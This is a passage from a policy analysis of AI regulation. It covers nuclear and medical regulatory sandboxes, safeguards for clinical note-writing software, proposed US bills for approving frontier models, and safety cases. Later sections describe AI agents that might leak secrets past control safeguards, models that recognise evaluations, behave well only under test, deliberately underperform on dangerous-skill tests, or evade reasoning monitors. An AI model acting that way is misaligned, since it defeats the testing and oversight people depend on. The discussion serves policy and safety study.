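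The scheme also needs a fixed end. The FDA could set a date for each device on which enforcement discretion lapses unless the maker has applied for authorisation, and state in advance which results would end it sooner. It could also publish the results for every device, including those whose makers drop out. Otherwise companies with bad results could leave without disclosing them, and the remaining devices would make the scheme look more successful than it was.

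## What the nuclear and medical sandboxes found

Britain's nuclear and medical device sandboxes leave the normal rules in place, so they are worthwhile only if regulators and developers learn something from them. The nuclear sandboxes were structured discussions about proposed systems. The medical one also ran some products on records of real cases.

### The nuclear pilot of 2023

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency ran what they described as the world's first nuclear sandbox. Plant operators, regulators and AI specialists examined two proposals in a series of workshops. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, Adelard wrote mock safety cases for the proposals, and participants looked for claims that nobody could support.

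One proposal was a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms would handle highly radioactive material. A person might steer the arms while the AI resisted dangerous movements, or the AI might work alone with a person watching from a distance. The participants didn't think anyone could yet estimate the AI's probability of failure, and worried that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour.

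Their main suggestion was to redesign the box to withstand any force the arms could exert. If the arms can't break the wall, nobody needs to know how often the AI would drive them into it. This seems to be the pilot's most useful finding, although a strong wall wouldn't remove every hazard. One participant asked whether a robot could reshape the material enough to risk a nuclear chain reaction.

The other proposal was to use AI to support claims about structural integrity, meaning that important parts of a plant won't crack or break. Human inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. An AI could advise them where to look or decide which parts they don't need to inspect. The second use is riskier because nobody would inspect a part that the AI had wrongly dismissed.

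The participants therefore wanted operators to start with AI that gives advice on equipment that doesn't affect safety. They also recommended freezing the AI's algorithm, since they doubted that anyone could justify a continuously learning system in a safety role. They said an operator that moves an AI to a new job should assume that the old training data are no longer adequate.

The two proposals raised very different questions, which ONR and the Environment Agency took as a reason to regulate AI through flexible principles. Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the same finding could justify separate, detailed rules for each use.

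### Weld images and radioactive waste

ONR's second project ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. It covered four applications from four nuclear companies, all using AI that learns from labelled examples and is then frozen. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) groups them into two use cases, inspecting welds and characterising waste.

| Task | What the AI would do | Performance | Other checks |
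|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Sort X-ray-style images into "cleared" and "with defects", then judge which defects matter | Target: a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews images with serious defects and a sample of the rest |
| Measuring sludge | Watch drops of sludge deform and estimate how runny it is | Target: at least two right out of every three drops | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container |
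| Sorting waste | Spot particular items by sight | Currently detects about 80% | A radiation detector checks the items the AI identifies |

By the zero-failure formula, a program could meet the weld target by finding every defect in a test with only 29 serious ones. Even 29 may be hard to collect, because manufacturers of nuclear parts make few bad welds. ONR suggests that developers consider using images from other applications or synthetic images. Artificial defects may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so a developer should keep as many real defects as possible for the final test.

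The target also allows dangerous mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have serious defects and the AI finds 90 of them. If a radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared images, they have only about a 40% chance of finding even one of the ten defective welds the AI missed. Human inspection has to meet the same 90% standard, so the AI may be no worse than current practice, but the recheck adds little protection.

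Developers can make the program more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. In this workflow, a false alarm mostly takes a few minutes of a radiographer's time, while a missed defect could eventually become a radioactive leak. A setting that found 98 of the 100 defects and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound welds would leave the radiographer only about 1,100 flagged images to review, which seems worthwhile. But the developers trained and tested their models only on images with defects, so their tests didn't measure how often the AI would flag a sound weld.

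The waste-sorting proposal is harder to accept as it stands. The manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the operators want to match that while working faster. The radiation detector can catch an item that the AI has wrongly picked out. But if the detector checks only the items the AI picks out, it can't catch the roughly one in five that the AI currently overlooks.

ONR's approach to this kind of uncertainty is to start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates, provided the system fails safely. For example, staff could check every item at first, then a smaller share once the AI had gone long enough without mistakes. Operators would have to plan for this when they design the facility, because inspection stations are hard to add or remove later.

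The project also found that nuclear companies have few staff who can judge an AI product bought from a supplier, which requires understanding both the AI and the job it does. The supplier may also want to keep some of the evidence secret, but the nuclear company remains legally responsible.

Staff may also lose skills that they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. There is some evidence of this in a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so something else may explain part of the fall.

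ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that it had seen limited information and that safety would depend on the detailed design. It was less careful in its news release, where it presented the project as proof that the industry could safely use AI in more ways than it had first proposed, without any change to the rules. The project was a series of workshops, which can't prove that. ONR also said the project had confirmed that Britain's goal-setting rules suit AI better than prescriptive ones, but the project didn't try the proposals under prescriptive rules.

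The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised an international version of these exercises, called RegLab. Its first AI case concerned plant monitoring. ONR drew on RegLab's methods for its own project. Such an exercise can show a supplier where regulators in different countries would ask different questions, but each country still makes its own decision.

### The medical cases

The MHRA's AI Airlock began with a pilot of four cases in April 2024. These cases included a program that predicts which patients with lung disease will get worse, and a service that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals. The pilot left three problems unresolved: how to keep an AI within its intended purpose, how to manage updates, and how to measure the performance of AI that analyses samples from patients. The second phase worked on these problems with seven products chosen from 51 applications, according to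 MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | Difficulty it raised |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients | Notes can contain things that nobody said |
| Nu | Coaches people in a weight-loss programme | Several harmless features can add up to a medical device |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises a hospital stay when a patient is discharged | Having one language model grade another is not enough |
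| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye diseases | There are too few patients to detect a decline reliably |
| DeepX AI | Helps decide which skin lesions need attention first | A good average can hide poor results on some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Predicts a biological marker from images of bowel tissue | The test it is compared with may be wrong |
| Octopath | Looks for signs of cancer in images of tissue | It may detect things that pathologists miss |

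Four of the seven took part only in workshops. TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler were also tested, and the MHRA called some of these tests "real-world". In the Airlock, this means that a product runs on past or synthetic data and isn't used in decisions about patients, so the tests couldn't show whether patients did better or worse.

The workshop on Nu, an app made by the healthcare company Numan, showed that a product's label can mislead. When participants discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they gave weight to wording and disclaimers, but when they saw concrete examples, they judged the product mainly by what it did. They accepted general advice about diet as wellness support, but became doubtful when the app explained a patient's own blood results. Regulators should therefore probably ask for sample conversations as well as a written statement of intended purpose.

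### What TORTUS wrote in its notes

The Airlock's most detailed evidence comes from TORTUS. Its maker wanted to know how often the software goes beyond writing down a consultation and adds something that could influence treatment. In one flagged note, the software wrote that a patient had no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos at work, although the patient had never said so. A doctor who relied on the note might rule out a work-related lung disease.

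The company divided each note into short pieces and checked whether the conversation or anything the doctor had typed in supported each piece. A language model then judged whether the unsupported pieces could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If it judged that even one could, the whole note counted as out of scope.

The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares the finished note with the conversation and removes or corrects unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens what doctors type into the software, for example to block a request for a treatment plan. The company reran real consultations in the background with each combination of safeguards, so doctors never saw the experimental notes. The results below come from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

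| Safeguards on | Simulated notes out of scope | Real notes out of scope | Precision in real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 0.970 |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 0.971 |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 0.990 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 0.989 |

The Shell clearly improved precision, the share of a note's pieces supported by the conversation or the doctor's typed text. It also roughly halved the share of real notes that were out of scope.

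The Context Guardrail worked in simulation but had no statistically significant effect on real consultations. The company's analysis used the proportion of each note that was out of scope, which barely changed despite the fall from 39% to 30%. In the simulations, every consultation included text the company had added to try to change the software's behaviour. Only 15% of real consultations included text typed by the doctor, and doctors rarely tried to misuse the software. The simulations therefore didn't match the operational profile and greatly overstated the guardrail's everyday value, though it may still be worth keeping for the rare cases of attempted misuse.

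The 39% figure is probably closer to the share of notes containing any unsupported statement than to the share in which the software acted like a diagnostic device. Without safeguards, 3.0% of the pieces in real notes were unsupported, and the language model flagged 2.9% as out of scope. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that the model flagged nearly every unsupported statement. That isn't surprising, since almost anything in a medical note could conceivably affect a decision.

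The company had planned for clinicians to label notes by hand, but used a language model instead, partly because time was short. The Safe Summarisation case found that this kind of grading isn't sufficient on its own. The TORTUS results are also inconsistent. With both safeguards on, 10% of simulated notes are listed as out of scope for any reason, but 12% are listed as out of scope for reasons other than diagnosis or prescriptions.

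### Why better notes may get less checking

With a precision of 0.989, many notes could still contain an error. If a typical note had 40 statements and errors were independent, about 36% of notes would contain at least one unsupported statement. Precision also doesn't measure omissions, so a note that left out a patient's allergy could still score 1.0.

TORTUS relies on doctors to read each note before it enters the patient's record. People at the MHRA's workshops thought doctors would probably read less carefully as they came to trust the software. Suppose 40-piece notes average 1.2 unsupported statements without the Shell and doctors catch 80% of them, leaving 0.24 per note. With both safeguards on, the average falls to 0.44, but if doctors then catch only 40%, about 0.26 will remain, so the records would be slightly worse even though the software had improved.

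The Airlock didn't measure whether this happens, so its warning about declining review is informed opinion. There is better evidence that doctors rely too much on AI in general. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The study shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experts, but not that their checking gets worse over time.

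Workshop participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much of it they change. Both measures could fall simply because the software had improved, so hospitals would also need to plant known errors in practice notes, as they could with scans.

The Airlock's experts disagreed about how accurate such software should be. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians pointed out that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy in their own notes. The most sensible proposal was to count errors and also weigh them by severity, since a misspelt street name matters much less than a wrong dose.

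### When the human answer may be wrong

Regulators usually judge a diagnostic program by comparing it with an accepted test or an expert's opinion. PANProfiler and Octopath raised the question of what to do when that reference can also be wrong.

If a laboratory test is right 95% of the time, a program is right 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on a positive-or-negative result in about 92% of cases. A regulator who assumed the laboratory test was always right would conclude that the program was 92% accurate, and even a perfect program would score only 95%.

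The PANProfiler study suggested reporting agreement instead of accuracy when the reference is imperfect. This is more honest, but it doesn't show whether the tool or the reference is right when they disagree. The developer could use a third method to settle those cases, and should also apply it to a sample of the cases where the two agree, because otherwise it would miss cases where both are wrong.

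PANProfiler doesn't give a definite answer in every case, so its developer also proposed measuring how often it does. This rate matters to a hospital because a program that is almost always right but answers in only half of cases would replace only half of the laboratory tests.

Octopath's developer reported that its program found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Chemical staining supported many of the extra detections, which suggests that the pathologists had missed those cells and that it wouldn't make sense to count them as errors by the program.

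But a better count could still lead to worse treatment. Pathologists grade some cancers partly by the number of dividing cells, using cut-offs that researchers set from human counts. If the cut-off for a higher grade were ten cells, a pathologist might count eight in a tumour where the program counted ten or eleven. The patient could then receive harsher treatment for the same tumour. Before such a program is used for grading, its developer would need to set new cut-offs by comparing the program's counts with what later happened to patients.

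### How far to trust these findings

The companies ran the Airlock's tests and analysed the results themselves, with advice from the MHRA. TORTUS had an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and concluded that developers of all such software should consider a system like the Shell. But it also published the 39% figure and admitted that one of its safeguards made no significant difference in practice, which makes its account more believable. Someone independent should still repeat the tests.

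None of these findings binds a regulator. The MHRA says neither its programme report nor the companies' case studies are formal guidance. ONR says a separate team will make any future decision about the systems it discussed. This separation matters because inspectors who have helped a company build its argument may find it harder to reject later.

The evaluations mostly measured whether people liked taking part. The research agency Woodnewton found that participants in the Airlock's second phase were very satisfied, though some found the workshops too theoretical. ONR's partners were similarly positive about its project. Satisfaction doesn't show that a product is safe, so better measures would be whether the sandbox found faults the developer had missed, and whether products that went through it later had fewer problems than similar ones that didn't.

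ONR is also considering asking industry to pay for future nuclear sandboxes, because government grants don't always arrive when companies need them. Industry funding could make the sandboxes more regular, but it would give companies more say over which questions regulators examine.

### What changed afterwards

The nuclear pilot contributed to the joint principles that the Canadian, British and American regulators published in 2024. After its second project, ONR planned to finish a handbook on sandboxing by the end of 2026 and to follow up on the weld and waste proposals in early 2027. That review may be more informative than the original findings, because it should show whether any company turned a mock safety case into a real one.

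When TORTUS entered the Airlock, it had certified its own software as a lowest-risk device. On 24 June 2026 the software became the first of its kind certified in the next class up, according to TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026). This means an approved body now checks the evidence for it. TORTUS calls the certification "years in the making", so the sandbox can't have been the only cause.

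The Airlock's participants had complained that British law didn't provide for PCCPs, the pre-approved plans for updates. Draft regulations published in 2026 would allow them, but only for products that an approved body oversees. This would exclude PANProfiler, whose developer had used the Airlock to ask how to handle an update that improved the program without changing its purpose. The government has funded the Airlock for another three years.

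The largest proposals came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure may not reflect wider opinion.

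The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central argument was that existing rules suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists four main proposals:

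- staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car
- continuous monitoring of AI devices in use
- a public way to look up safety information about each device, including incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA

Staged authorisation would be a much bigger step than the Airlock. It would let new AI models treat patients under close supervision before full authorisation, so the first patients would rely on weaker evidence, as they do in the FDA's TEMPO pilot. The MHRA could limit the danger by requiring a background trial, like the one TORTUS ran, before any patient is exposed. It should also decide in advance how many patients may use a product at each stage and which results would end the trial, and measure how well supervisors catch mistakes, since the scheme depends on their doing so.

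The government has promised a formal response. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. A hospital that adopts AI because it is short of radiologists may also lack the staff to supervise it.

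## Requiring approval for general-purpose AI models

A regulator can refuse to approve an insulin app or a reactor's protection system that does its stated job badly. A general-purpose AI model inside that app has no single job, and no American law requires the model's maker to get approval before releasing it. Several members of Congress and some AI companies now want the government to be able to stop "frontier" models, the most capable ones, before they cause harm.

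### What drug and reactor approval takes for granted

Drug and reactor regulators rely on a stated use, known hazards, accepted tests, enough expertise to judge the results, and the power to refuse approval. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and it makes the other four harder to establish.

A drug's label names the disease it treats and the dose. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but then a professional has at least considered the patient. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model is untested, and often no professional is involved. It is also unclear what the regulator would be approving, because the same model can answer homework questions in one product and control a company's servers in another. A customer may also be able to retrain a copy for work its maker never considered.

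Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that rules copied from medicine would fit frontier AI badly. Nobody can put probabilities on many of the possible harms, the harms can spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share in building and running one product. They didn't rule out approval, but they wanted regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

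Because a general-purpose model has no specified use to test, most proposals ask whether it could contribute to a few specific catastrophes, whoever uses it. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in 2026 named a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Testers can work with such a list, but as with the list of accidents for a reactor, they will miss any danger that isn't on it, such as a tendency to confuse milligrams with micrograms.

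Approving general-purpose AI models would need a different standard of proof from approving drugs. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for the patients who take it. Nobody can add up the benefits of everything a model might do, and if someone used a model to engineer a pandemic, most of the victims would never have used the model. The regulator would have to set a maximum acceptable risk, which is closer to the "adequate protection" standard in American reactor law.

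Supporters of approval admit that the tests are immature. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution* argues that the government should license private testers because the tests "don't exist yet". A law can come before the tests, as when Congress required well-controlled drug studies in 1962 and the FDA didn't define them until 1970. But researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, and no similarly established method can show that a model won't help somebody build a weapon. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for "earnest consideration" of approval, therefore recommends that governments take several preparatory steps first.

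The regulator would also need the expertise to check developers' work, as NRC staff can by repeating a developer's calculations with their own codes. The closest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. A draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is roughly a tenth of the NRC's budget, and CAISI would compete with AI companies for the same staff.

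Refusing permission to sell an AI model may come too late to prevent harm. The model can do harm inside the company that built it, and if the company publishes the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), nobody can recall the copies. The regulator would need to step in earlier, as drug and nuclear law already allow. The FDA has 30 days to stop a new drug's first human trial, and British nuclear inspectors can set hold points during construction, where work cannot continue without their permission.

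More money and research could improve the tests and the regulator, but they can't give the model a single use.

### Safety cases for advanced models

A safety case, the structured argument that British nuclear operators write, doesn't need a standard test, because the developer chooses and defends the evidence. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out four kinds of argument an AI developer could make.

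| Argument | What the developer claims | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe | It expires as models improve |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried | The model may find a way around them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | Somebody has to show that the advisers are credible |

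The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it is unable to cause serious harm, but this argument is already starting to fail. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that both companies and regulators could base decisions on safety cases, though they thought the methods needed more work before anyone could rely on them heavily. Other researchers then tried to write safety cases. In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak secrets. In their sketch, testers build a version of the agent that does try to leak them, and the developer measures how often the safeguards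 catch it.

Suppose the safeguards stop all 300 attempts. By the 3/p rule, this supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. At a success rate of 1 in 100, an agent that could keep trying would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company shuts the agent down the first time it is caught, the chance stays at about 1%. So the case depends at least as much on what the company does after an alarm as on how good the alarm is. It also assumes that the testers are as good at cheating as the agent would be.

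In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its own models was very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed it. The report was close to a real safety case, but METR had no power to refuse approval. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had argued earlier that year that companies probably wouldn't manage to write convincing safety cases if AI kept advancing quickly, and probably wouldn't hold a model back for lack of one.

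Leveson's objection to safety cases applies here too, because a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release will find reasons to think the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers write an opposing case for why the model is dangerous. That seems well worth doing, provided the company doesn't choose the reviewers.

### Who could stop a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but rejects a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would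 work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. The law would also limit how quickly a company could use each new model to develop the next, and hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version for its own models and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A wait slows the race to build new models, but it produces evidence of safety only if someone uses the time for testing.

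On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Altman and Brockman would put the burden of proof on developers but did not say who would judge the proof.

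*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
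| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally. Most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

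The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug law, because the developer can't release a model until the regulator accepts it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have intervened only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, which supported the bill. That would have left much of the burden of proof with the regulator.

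Anthropic's own draft bill did the same. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, so it would have exceeded that threshold. But nobody had tested it, so the FDA would have had no evidence of the danger in advance. The draft did require evaluations, which would help, but companies could pay the evaluators, as device makers pay notified bodies.

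Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Amodei's November plan goes much further. Parekh describes part of it as "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk.

### The case against approval

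David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the many small custom models businesses now use can't support those costs.

The arithmetic supports Sacks. A $10 million model evaluation would equal 0.1% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year and half of annual sales for one that sells $20 million. A law could exempt small developers, and the July FRONTIER Act required independent verification only for "very large" ones. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would be safer than one based on its developer's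 size, but someone would still have to test the model to see whether it qualified.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for its rivals, while Hashim thought its October draft was too light on Anthropic. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they call for opposite corrections, so we can't use "capture" to settle how strict the law should be. The concern is more useful for deciding who should write the details. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues from the left that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to design it.

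*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has preferred to work with the companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Working with the companies is quicker than passing a law, but a company can leave a voluntary accord when it has the most to lose by staying.

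Delaying or refusing approval would also do more harm for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because it would hold up every product that needs the model, including good medical products, rather than affecting patients with one disease.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a deeper objection in 2024, arguing that safety isn't a property of a model. A request for a polite email asking a customer to confirm their details could come from a bank or a fraudster, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them. More careful testing won't change that, so they would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as email filters. Their argument is convincing for fraud but less so for a new pathogen, where the other defences are poor and one successful attack could kill millions. It also doesn't help much if the model itself acts against its developer.

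### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug or a pipe, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. Cars have been built to do this. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because invented scenarios often contain unrealistic details, such as a password lying in plain view or a company that doesn't exist.

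In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card (its own document on testing) for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

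There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily do so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous action, the usual formula supports a claim that it acts dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. But only the 300 tests it didn't recognise are evidence of how it would behave in real use, and they support a claim of only fewer than 1 in 100. The testers can't correct for this unless they know how often the model recognised a test, and its output may not reveal that. If it recognises every test, running more of them adds no evidence about real use.

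This most weakens arguments that a model is trustworthy. It can also weaken arguments from inability, because a model could deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills. Control arguments are less affected, since the testers supply the bad behaviour themselves.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by putting instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to run a model on real work without using its output, as in the shadow deployment that the FDA describes. This suits a narrow tool such as a scan reader, because it can be tested on real scans, with little to distinguish the test from ordinary use. It doesn't suit the catastrophes on the legislators' lists, because nobody can give a model a real chance to release a pathogen. For those, regulators will need safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves, and better ways to examine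 what happens inside it.

### One model in a hospital and a reactor design office

A regulator could approve a general-purpose model once, or approve each high-stakes use of it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' dictated prescriptions into electronic orders, and a reactor design office uses the same model to copy numbers from engineering documents into the input files for a physics code. In both places, the model gets the unit wrong for 1 number in 10,000.

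If the hospital handles 2,000 prescriptions a day with one dose in each, it will get about one wrong dose every five days. Writing milligrams instead of micrograms makes a dose a thousand times too large, which could kill the patient within hours. But a simple program can block any dose outside the normal range for that drug. At the design office, an input file with 5,000 numbers has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. Nobody is in immediate danger, and the engineers have months to check the file. But if they miss the error, it could make the fuel look cooler than it is for as long as the plant relies on that calculation.

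A regulator that approved the model once, after testing whether it could help with weapons and cyberattacks, probably wouldn't notice the unit errors. Even if it did, it couldn't judge whether a rate of 1 in 10,000 was good enough, because that depends on the dose limits in the hospital and the checks in the design office. The FDA and the NRC are much better placed to ask about these. They could also test the model on old prescriptions and input files, which look just like the real work.

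But approving only the uses would leave gaps. Neither agency would check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or how its supplier uses it internally. The agencies might also be slow to notice that faults in different products had the same cause. If an update made the unit errors ten times as frequent, the hospital would get two wrong doses a day and nearly every input file would contain an error, but each agency would see only one of these problems. And if 50 medical and nuclear products used the model, it would be wasteful for 50 companies to look for hidden misbehaviour separately, especially since most of them couldn't examine the model's internals.

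It would probably be better to review both the model and its high-stakes uses, but separately. One regulator would assess the dangers that are similar across uses and share its findings with the other regulators, perhaps through the supplier files that the FDA has suggested. The FDA and the NRC would still require evidence for each high-stakes use, and wouldn't accept approval of the model as proof that it can copy a dose correctly. Low-stakes uses, such as planning dinners, would need no further approval.

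Approving the model centrally creates a new danger for the hospital. If the regulator discovers that criminals can use the model for serious cyberattacks and orders it offline, the design office loses a few weeks. The hospital has to go back to typing its orders immediately, with staff who are out of practice and may make more mistakes that week than the model would have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government either suspend or restrict a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Restricting it makes more sense here, for example by closing public access while the hospital keeps a frozen version that handles only prescriptions. To do that quickly, the regulator would need a list of the hospitals and plants that depend on the model, in addition to the public registry of large developers that the same version of the bill included,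 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.
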